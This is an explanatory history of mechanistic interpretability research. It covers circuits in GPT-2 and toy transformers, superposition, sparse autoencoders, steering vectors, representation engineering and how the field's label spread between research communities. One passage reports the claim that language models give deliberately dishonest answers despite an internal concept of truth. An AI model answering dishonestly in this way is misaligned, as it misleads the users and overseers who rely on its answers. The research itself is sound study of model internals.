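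Later work tested what induction heads contribute and studied how they form. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models as they predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while the model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence from ordinary language models with MLPs, although the task was narrow and suited to induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training can move the weights of a simplified transformer in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head.

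### The indirect object circuit

In November 2022, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which analysed a behaviour in GPT-2 small, a full language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so they called the task indirect object identification. The model can solve it by finding the names, ruling out the one that appears twice and giving the other.

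The researchers worked backwards from the output, first finding the attention heads that affected the answer most, then the heads that affected those heads. They tested one connection at a time by patching in activations from sentences with different names. The resulting circuit contains 26 heads.

| Type of head | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detects that "John" has appeared before |
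| Previous-token | 2 | Copies information about each token to the next position |
| Induction | 4 | Detects the repeated name by a second route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carries this information to the end of the sentence and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
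| Backup name mover | 8 | Copies the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

The researchers were surprised to find that removing all three name movers reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only about 5%, because the backup heads took over. The second copy of x1 in the modified toy network had the same effect.

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, all based on the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", averaged over many sentences.

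Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's performance. The researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The full model had a score difference of 3.56, and the circuit reached 87% of that, a gap of 0.46.

A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both. A circuit without the backup heads could be faithful as long as no heads were removed. But removing the name movers would ruin that circuit's performance and barely affect the model's, which would show that the circuit was incomplete.

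The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing a backup head has little effect while the name movers still work, so researchers may remove other heads first. A head passes if removing it makes a large difference for at least one choice of other heads to remove first.

The circuit did well on these tests but did not fully pass the one for completeness. When the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations of heads to remove, they found some that left the circuit and the model with very different results. The researchers acknowledged that gaps remained in their understanding.

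The faithfulness score also depends on which sentences are used to compute the averages. The replacement sentences had the same structure as the originals, so the averages still indicated that a name should come next. The circuit explains how GPT-2 selects between Mary and John, but not how it predicts that the next word is a name.

### Modular addition

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted the third result online in August 2022, and Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues posted a fuller version, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in January 2023. They trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37.

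The network was trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It first memorised them and failed on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, it learned to answer the unseen pairs too, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what it had learned.

They found that the network represents numbers as angles and adds them using trigonometry. This is like adding on a clock face with 113 hours, where the hand turns by the first number and then by the second. The count restarts from zero each time the hand passes the top, so the hand ends on the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

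1. It converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far around the clock each unit moves.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values to obtain the angle of the sum, using identities taught in school such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

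For the example above, c = 37 makes a + b − c equal to 113, which is a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1. With only one value of k, a wrong answer can come close. If k is 14, the neighbouring answer 38 scores 0.71. The network added up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations, then tested whether the network depended on them. Predictions got worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, but improved slightly on unseen pairs when they kept only those five, so the rest was mostly noise. They repeated similar measurements throughout training and found that the trigonometric mechanism had grown gradually, well before accuracy suddenly improved.

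The account describes only how this network does modular addition. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture could lead a transformer to solve the same task with a different algorithm, which is a counterexample to the strongest form of the universality claim in *Zoom In*.

### The standard these results set

All three accounts identify particular components and describe a step-by-step algorithm precisely enough to program, and researchers tested each algorithm by changing the network. Vig and colleagues had already located components, and Geiger and colleagues had tested an algorithm. The work on induction heads and modular addition did both and also traced the algorithm to the weights.

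The accounts also fell short of the reverse engineering that the 2021 definition describes. The account of induction heads covers one step in a longer process. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full explanation of how a model continues "ABABA" with "B" would also cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the head's contribution into a prediction. The account of the indirect object circuit covers more of the path from input to output, but only for sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. The account of modular addition covers the whole path, but for a network that performs only that task.

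Researchers had a complete account of a toy model and partial accounts of larger ones. Attention heads made the partial accounts possible because they are separate components whose roles researchers could often identify. MLP layers, which hold the majority of the weights in most transformers, had no such convenient units. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on these layers "a major weakness of our work".

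## From circuits to directions: sparse autoencoders, steering and representation engineering, 2022 to 2024

In the MLP layers of language models, few neurons respond to a single understandable thing. From 2022, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for better units of analysis among the directions in a layer's activations. In 2023, several groups showed that adding such a direction to a running model could change its output, without anyone needing to know how the model worked. Both lines of work shifted attention from weights and components to activations and produced several of the methods later called "mechanistic interpretability".

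### Superposition

Olah and colleagues had suspected in 2020 that networks spread features across many neurons to save space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen. They trained very small networks to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover all five. They weighted some features more heavily in the training score and varied how often each feature was zero.

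When the features were rarely zero, the network stored only the two most important of the five, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In the pentagon, features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1. The other four features are absent, but measuring along the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31, and measuring along the remaining two gives −0.81. The network can remove these errors by subtracting 0.31 from every measurement and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. That leaves 0.69 for the feature that is present and zero for the rest.

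Now suppose two non-neighbouring features are both present. They partly cancel, so each measures only 0.19, while the absent feature between them measures 0.62. After the same correction, the network misses both features that are present and detects one that isn't. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is usually zero and few occur together.

A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold far more features than neurons, and each neuron would then respond to many features. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over from their toy models to real networks. The hypothesis still has critics, including Cammarata, who challenged it in 2026.

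"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes the difficulty of defining a feature and considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It uses the third, which it describes as slightly circular. Researchers who search for features therefore have no agreed list of correct answers to check their results against.

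### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and outnumber neurons, researchers have to find those directions before they can learn much from the weights. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to find them in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

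Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder calculates how active each feature i is:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_i by that number and adds up the results to approximate the original activations:

x̂ = b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

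Training adjusts the weights w_i, the directions d_i and the constants b to reduce

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ·(f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the feature values.

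Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can write the activations (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error. The feature values add up to 2.8 for the first description and 2 for the second, so the penalty favours the second, which uses a single feature. This choice would be wrong if the network had combined two separate features. The method assumes, without testing, that sparse descriptions are the right ones.

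Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096 features. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a researcher to choose a property in advance, but its training doesn't account for how the model uses its activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe class it as an unsupervised form of linear probe and argue that many criticisms of probing also apply to it, including the lack of causal evidence.

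### Labelling and testing a feature

A trained autoencoder produces numbered directions without labels. To label one, researchers look at the text that activates it, propose a description, and test that description.

One feature in the small transformer seemed to respond to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The feature did not respond to some Arabic text, such as a common prefix meaning "the", which activated a different feature.

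This evidence shows that the script is decodable along that direction. To test whether the model used the direction, Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero while the model read Arabic text, and its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. When they held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the generated text matched the feature's label. These results were an independent check because the autoencoder was not trained on how its features affect the model's output.

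They had chosen the Arabic feature because it was easy to test. For a broader sample, a co-author, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He judged each at several levels of activity, because a neuron can look consistent when a researcher sees only the examples that activate it most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable and 0 meant he could not propose a description.

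Features also did better than neurons in automated tests. Anthropic's Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, then used that description to judge which output tokens the feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights, much as probing researchers had used untrained networks. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. Training had therefore added structure that the autoencoder could find.

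When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. These figures measure how well the approximation preserves the model's performance, not whether people can interpret the features. Bricken and colleagues called the split into features "just the beginning of the work of mechanistic interpretability", with circuits still to come. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description.

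### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved on to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

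One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated around 1,000 examples of text that activated the feature, and it rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the label. Some weaker activations were on text about other San Francisco landmarks. Although the autoencoder was trained only on text, the feature also responded to pictures of the bridge. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek.

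The researchers then clamped the feature, holding it at a chosen value, which adds a multiple of its direction to the activations. When they clamped it at 10 times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version online for 24 hours in May 2024. The company's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how this version recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. Anthropic wrote that finding and altering such features made it "more confident that we're beginning to understand how large language models really work".

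The demonstration does support the label. The researchers had named the feature from the text that activated it, and its effect on the output fitted that name. But they activated it at 10 times its maximum, in conversations where it would normally have been inactive. The result shows how the rest of the model responds to an extreme input, but not how the model uses the feature when someone asks about San Francisco, or which weights compute it.

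Another experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, closer to ordinary use, involved a feature that responds to programming errors. It became active when a variable name was misspelt "rihgt" in any of three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and other errors. When the researchers clamped the feature to a high value on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output that correct code would have given. The researchers noted that the examples of faulty code showed only what activates the feature, and that they needed steering to show that it affects Claude's output.

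### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

Steering is older than sparse autoencoders and does not depend on them. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to research on word embeddings after 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues popularised arithmetic such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction associated with gender, and adding that direction to the vector for "king" gives a point near "queen". Researchers later used the same method on faces in image generators, adding a direction that made a face smile.

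According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, critics of word embeddings soon noticed that some interesting properties of the embeddings did not affect the behavior of models that used them, and that word frequency influenced the embeddings' geometry more than meaning did.

In a language model, a steering vector acts in the middle of a computation, and the remaining layers continue from the altered activations. The early methods were laborious. A 2020 system by Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to push activations towards a chosen attribute. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues searched for a new vector for each target sentence through repeated small adjustments. The methods of 2023 mostly replaced the search with subtraction. The steering vector v is the average activation on prompts with the wanted property minus the average on prompts with its opposite. While the model processes a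 new prompt, researchers replace the activations h at one layer with

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength.

Take an invented layer with three activations. Two cheerful prompts give (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), with an average of (3, 2, 2). Two gloomy prompts give (1, 2, 2) and (1, 0, 4), with an average of (1, 1, 3). The steering vector is

v = (3, 2, 2) − (1, 1, 3) = (2, 1, −1)

On a new prompt, the activations are (1, 2, 3). Steering with α = 2 gives

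h' = (1, 2, 3) + 2·(2, 1, −1) = (5, 4, 1)

Suppose the rest of the model produces a cheerful next word when the first activation is larger than the third, and a gloomy one when it is smaller. The first minus the third was 1 − 3 = −2, which would have produced a gloomy word. It is now 5 − 1 = 4, which produces a cheerful one. Each unit of α adds 3 to this difference, so the word becomes cheerful once α exceeds two thirds.

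The second activation also rose, from 2 to 4, although it doesn't affect this choice. Perhaps the cheerful prompts happened to be more formal. A steering vector contains every average difference between the two groups of prompts, including unintended ones.

### Activation addition

The simplest version uses one prompt in each group. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love", multiplied the difference and added it near the start of a new prompt, a method they called activation addition. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers chose this example as the most striking of three attempts, so their measured results are better evidence.

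In one of those tests, they added a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL's activations. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

In another experiment, two models had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. A separate classifier checked whether they had succeeded, and another language model measured how unnatural the text was.

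| Model | Wanted change | Success without steering | Success with steering | Unnaturalness without steering | Unnaturalness with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 | Negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| OPT | Positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 | Positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

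Steering helped in every case but made the text less natural. Another method turned OPT's positive reviews negative more often than steering did (63.1% of the time), but its text had an unnaturalness score of 68.4. The wedding vector had almost no effect on answers to a set of general-knowledge questions.

Turner and colleagues argued from their results that models represent features as directions and use those directions. The results support the claim about representation better than the claim about use, because adding to an activation can change the output even if the network never uses that activation, as with h4 in the toy network. Unlike h4, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector comes from differences that arise on real prompts. But to show that the model relies on those differences, researchers would have to remove or swap them at their natural size.

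### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. For every attention head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe on the head's output to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the answers the model generated.

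"Inference-Time Intervention" selected the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs at every token while the model wrote an answer. It shifted each head's output in the direction from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones, by a multiple of the standard deviation along that direction.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could score perfectly on truthfulness alone by always replying "I have no comment". For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger shifts eventually lowered the score, as the model more often declined to answer.

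Li and colleagues also compared directions on the original LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each. The score was 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with random directions, so just disturbing the model did not help. The direction learned by a probe raised the score to 34.8%, and the difference between averages raised it to 42.3%. The direction that best separated true answers from false ones was therefore not the best for changing what the model wrote.

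Another comparison limited each method to 5% of the questions. Steering scored 43.5%, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, and using both scored 51.4%. Steering with the same vectors also improved multiple-choice accuracy on three question sets other than TruthfulQA, by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

Li and colleagues cited mechanistic interpretability as a related field that aimed to reverse engineer networks. They did not claim to understand mechanistically what their own method did to the model's representations, and left that question for future work.

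### Representation engineering

In October 2023, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety introduced the term "representation engineering" for the combination of reading and steering directions. Their paper, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023), presented the approach as a "top-down" alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which they described as working from the bottom up through neurons and circuits.

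Zou and colleagues based the contrast on neuroscience, where the Sherringtonian view explains thought through connections between individual neurons and the Hopfieldian view explains it through patterns of activity across whole populations. They thought the Sherringtonian view had succeeded with simple mechanisms but less so with complex ones, and they wanted an AI counterpart to the Hopfieldian view. They also argued that finding circuits took a lot of manual work, while many of the safety benefits that circuit researchers hoped for were already within reach.

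They also doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because some networks still work well after researchers remove entire layers. That argument is weaker, because a circuit can include redundant parts, such as the backup heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit. Redundancy does make circuits harder to find and describe, though.

Representation engineering has two parts. For reading, Zou and colleagues introduced linear artificial tomography, named by analogy with brain scans:

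1. Put a range of examples into a template that asks about a concept, such as "The amount of truthfulness is".
2. Record the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
3. Take differences between pairs of examples and find the direction along which these differences vary most. This is the reading vector.
4. Score a new example by measuring its activations along that vector.

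This usually takes between 5 and 128 examples. The third step, principal component analysis, uses no labels, but the researchers used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

On TruthfulQA, three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32.3% accuracy when scored by the probabilities they gave each option. Choosing the option with the highest score along the reading vector was right 56.8% to 60.7% of the time, depending on the examples used to find the vector. Zou and colleagues concluded that the models had a consistent internal concept of truth and that many of their wrong answers were dishonest.

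The scores support only the weaker claim that truth is decodable. Zou and colleagues distinguished four kinds of evidence. Correlation shows that activity goes along with a concept, and they acknowledged that reading vectors alone provide only this. Manipulation tests whether changing the activity has an effect. Termination removes the activity to test whether it is necessary, and recovery restores it to test whether it is sufficient. Their experiments mostly tested correlation and manipulation.

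For control, they could add or subtract the reading vector, as in ordinary steering, or remove whatever part of the activations lies along it:

h' = h − ((h · v) / (v · v))·v

Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). A reading vector pushes every input the same way, so "Representation Engineering" also tested calculating a new vector for each input by running it with two contrasting prompts. This worked considerably better but took more computation. A third method trained small additions to the weights that permanently produce a similar shift. These techniques raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over the standard result, which is evidence that they can manipulate a model's behavior.

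None of this required an account of how a model computes truthfulness, and Zou and colleagues did not present it as mechanistic interpretability. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, still listed representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability as different approaches. By 2026 the term "mechanistic interpretability" had broadened to include such methods. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, included probing, activation steering and representation engineering in a table of mechanistic interpretability techniques. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, counted linear artificial tomography among the field's advanced methods, alongside automated circuit discovery. Both 2026 surveys still define the field as the study of the algorithms inside networks.

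### Steering as a debugging tool

Steering remains attractive because it usually needs less data than further training and leaves the model's weights unchanged (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

Researchers now also use steering with sparse autoencoders to look for the causes of errors. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for examining CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tool listed the autoencoder features that contributed most to a classification and let them turn each one down to zero or up to double its value. In one demonstration, a related medical model misclassified a picture of a melanoma because someone had placed the word "regular" over it. Switching off a feature that responded to text in images restored the correct answer.

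The eight participants worked on a similar problem with misleading text and on a gender bias in how CLIP classified people's jobs. Once they could steer the model rather than only inspect its features, all eight began testing their ideas by changing features and watching the result, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded. Participants also worried about side effects and about whether a correction for one image would work on others.

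Seven of the eight participants identified the problem with misleading text, and all eight identified the gender bias. Everyone corrected both errors by steering, including some who had not worked out what was wrong or which feature was responsible.

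## How the label passed between research communities, 2022 to 2026

"Mechanistic interpretability" came to include probing and steering partly because the people using the name changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the term first described a kind of research and later also named a research community. They add two cultural senses to the narrow technical sense (discovering causal mechanisms) and the broad technical sense (describing a model's internals). The narrow cultural sense covers any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural sense covers any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

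The technical senses depend on what a paper does, while the narrow cultural sense depends on who wrote it, so a paper can fit one sense but not another. In 2020, language researchers patched activations in GPT-2 to look for causes inside the network. Their work fits the narrow technical sense but not the narrow cultural one, because they did not belong to the group that used the name. If a member of that group only lists the texts that activate a neuron, the work fits the narrow cultural sense but not the narrow technical one.

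Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' networks and background. Authors count as members of the mechanistic interpretability community if they entered the field through it or through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and as members of the older community if they have close ties to interpretability research at ACL conferences. The language researcher Jacob Andreas similarly wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

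Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community before the newer one began studying language models. Their account of the dispute between the communities relies heavily on social media posts, which show that some researchers complained but not how many agreed. The technical precedents they cite are easier to check.

### A second community in language research

In 2020, machine learning research focused mostly on computer vision. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) referred to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as to any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. Many researchers then moved to language, attracted by large transformers such as GPT-3, as did the Circuits team. Olah's contrast between mechanistic interpretability and saliency maps meant much less in language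 research. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of existing work, but credit the newcomers with going further in places. For example, earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together.

Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They had often become convinced that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, most of their research appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI alignment argued against publishing interpretability results because they feared the findings would speed up the development of dangerous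 AI.

This separation made it easy for each group to overlook the other. Language researchers rarely posted on the forums, and the newcomers may have taken their absence as a lack of interest. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many language researchers did not know that the forums had produced a new research community.

The new community also had its own funding and training. Charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been an important way into the field for people without a background in machine learning. In summer 2024, MATS ran a ten-week research phase in Berkeley that included mechanistic interpretability alongside topics such as model evaluations and governance. One participant later co-founded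 Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

### Nanda's guide and the ROME paper

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda avoided a strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability in the 2022 guide where he credited activation patching to a paper by Meng and colleagues. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" from other interpretability research in its culture, its "research taste" and its standards for judging evidence.

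In the guide, Nanda also classified individual methods. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but ROME, the method for editing a model's facts that Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, as non-mechanistic, even though ROME uses activation patching.

A possible defence of this is that researchers can use patching to learn what an activation causes, whereas they edit a model to change its output. A tool can therefore belong to mechanistic interpretability even if some of the projects that use it do not. But a rule based on purpose would also exclude most steering, which later came to be called mechanistic interpretability too.

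The name also lost its original contrast with saliency maps, the methods Olah had wanted to leave behind. By 2024, mechanistic interpretability researchers were again using gradient-based attribution, the family of calculations behind those maps, as one of their tools.

### Complaints of reinvention

The newer community began publishing at academic conferences around 2023, and language researchers began complaining publicly that it ignored their work. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the survey *Probing Classifiers*, called work on representation engineering important but said it failed to engage with "a large body of work on these topics". Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2024, Tim Davidson described watching the mechanistic interpretability community "rediscover" curved structures in activations that other researchers had already studied.

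Belinkov's complaint shows how far the cultural sense of the term had spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe use the complaint as an example of friction with the mechanistic interpretability community, even though Zou and colleagues had presented representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. For that purpose, Zou and colleagues' background mattered more than the contrast they had drawn.

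The complaints had some basis. Popular tutorials often began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, which left out the control tasks and causal tests of the previous five years. Language researchers had also worked on sparse encodings since at least 2018, well before Anthropic's sparse autoencoders popularized them. That work was a precedent for the method, but nobody in 2018 had described later findings such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The more serious problem with overlooking the older work was that newcomers who did not know about control tasks could easily read too much into a probe's accuracy.

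BlackboxNLP, the older community's main workshop, tried to bring the two groups together. Belinkov, one of its founders, publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit papers to language conferences, and the divide came up in a panel discussion on mechanistic interpretability at the 2023 workshop. Nanda conceded that his community had begun to take part in general machine-learning conferences but had made no similar effort with the specialised language venues that shared its aims. ACL's preprint policy, which it changed by 2024, had also discouraged some researchers from submitting.

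Language researchers were meanwhile adopting the name. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to incentives. Students needed advisers, and grant-makers needed people to fund. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that prospective PhD students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Established researchers could also use the name to show that they were following the newer work. As more of them did so, the name stopped distinguishing the two communities and acquired its broad cultural sense.

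The older community remained distinct from the newer one. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) still describes the workshop's subject as "interpreting and explaining NLP models" and invites ideas from linguistics, psychology and neuroscience.

### Three workshops, 2024 to 2026

Workshops that members of the field organised at large machine-learning conferences help date the changes in how it was described. The first took place in Vienna in July 2024. In the call for papers (ICML, 2024), the organisers defined mechanistic interpretability as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". They added that researchers often do this by examining weights and activations to find circuits.

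The organisers also treated representation engineering and linear probing, both now commonly called mechanistic interpretability, as rivals to it. They asked whether mechanistic interpretability could win a "fair fight" on a practical task against "strong non-mechanistic baselines such as representation engineering" or fine-tuning (training a model further). Elsewhere in the call, they asked where it offered an advantage over linear probing.

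But the same page also mentions researchers who had used "techniques from mechanistic interpretability" to edit and control models, citing the ROME paper and the activation addition of Turner and colleagues as examples. Activation addition and representation engineering can both steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, yet the page presents activation addition as an application of the field and representation engineering as a baseline outside it. The organisers may have followed the way Zou and colleagues described their own work on representation engineering. ROME's classification had also changed since Nanda's guide, although Nanda was one of the seven organisers. The page's two statements are compatible if mechanistic techniques can serve non-mechanistic ends, but a reader of the call would find it hard to tell which work counted as part of the field.

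The prizes suggest that the workshop already covered more than reverse engineering in practice. The winning paper was about the geometry of concepts in language models, and the runner-up introduced a method for reading information from activations. The third-place paper tested hypotheses about circuits.

The next workshop, a year later, was at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. In the July 2025 call for papers, Nanda, writing for the organisers, invited work that improved researchers' ability to "use the internal states of neural networks to understand them" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). In an August reminder, the organisers added that they took "an expansive view of what furthering the field can mean" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). That phrase describes which contributions were welcome, and a workshop could take an expansive view of contributions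 to a narrowly defined field. The reference to internal states is the bigger change, because it covers a study that only probes activations and makes no claim about an algorithm.

The organisers gave a fuller definition on the home page of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025). They described the field as developing principled methods to analyse a model's weights and activations, and using the results to better understand its behaviour and "the computation underlying it". The last phrase still allows for the original goal, but the definition no longer mentions reverse engineering, algorithms or circuits.

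The organisers of the third workshop, in Seoul in July 2026, kept this definition word for word (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026). Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a shorter one, "the study of how neural networks function", which does not require a researcher to look inside the network. The organisers also planned a debate on the division that had developed in the field between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Their April announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), invited submissions on "all aspects of mechanistic interpretability", from tools and applications to theory.

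| Workshop | How the organisers described the field | Submissions | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, Vienna, July 2024 | Reverse engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms that people can understand | 143 | 93 accepted papers |
| NeurIPS, San Diego, December 2025 | Analysing weights and activations to gain insight into behaviour and computation | 320 | More than 600 attendees |
| ICML, Seoul, July 2026 | The same definition as in 2025, and "the study of how neural networks function" | 801 | About 200 places for posters at the venue |

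Submissions more than doubled each time. The number of researchers probably grew more slowly, because individuals were submitting more papers and AI tools had made papers much easier to produce. Papers with a single author rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. It is also unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from the wider definition, because the rest of AI research was growing quickly too. The older community was not small when the newcomers overlooked it, as the first BlackboxNLP workshop had already attracted more than 600 sign-ups in 2018.

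A call for papers is weak evidence of what most researchers meant by the term, because it is also an advertisement and organisers have good reason to make it welcoming. But Nanda helped to organise all three workshops, so a change of organisers doesn't fully explain the change in wording.

People from both sides of the earlier disputes also took part in the workshops. Saphra was on the 2024 panel, and NeurIPS listed Wiegreffe among the organisers for 2025. Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 tests of saliency maps, was also an organiser that year. Olah and Been Kim, a co-author of the 2018 study, gave keynote talks.

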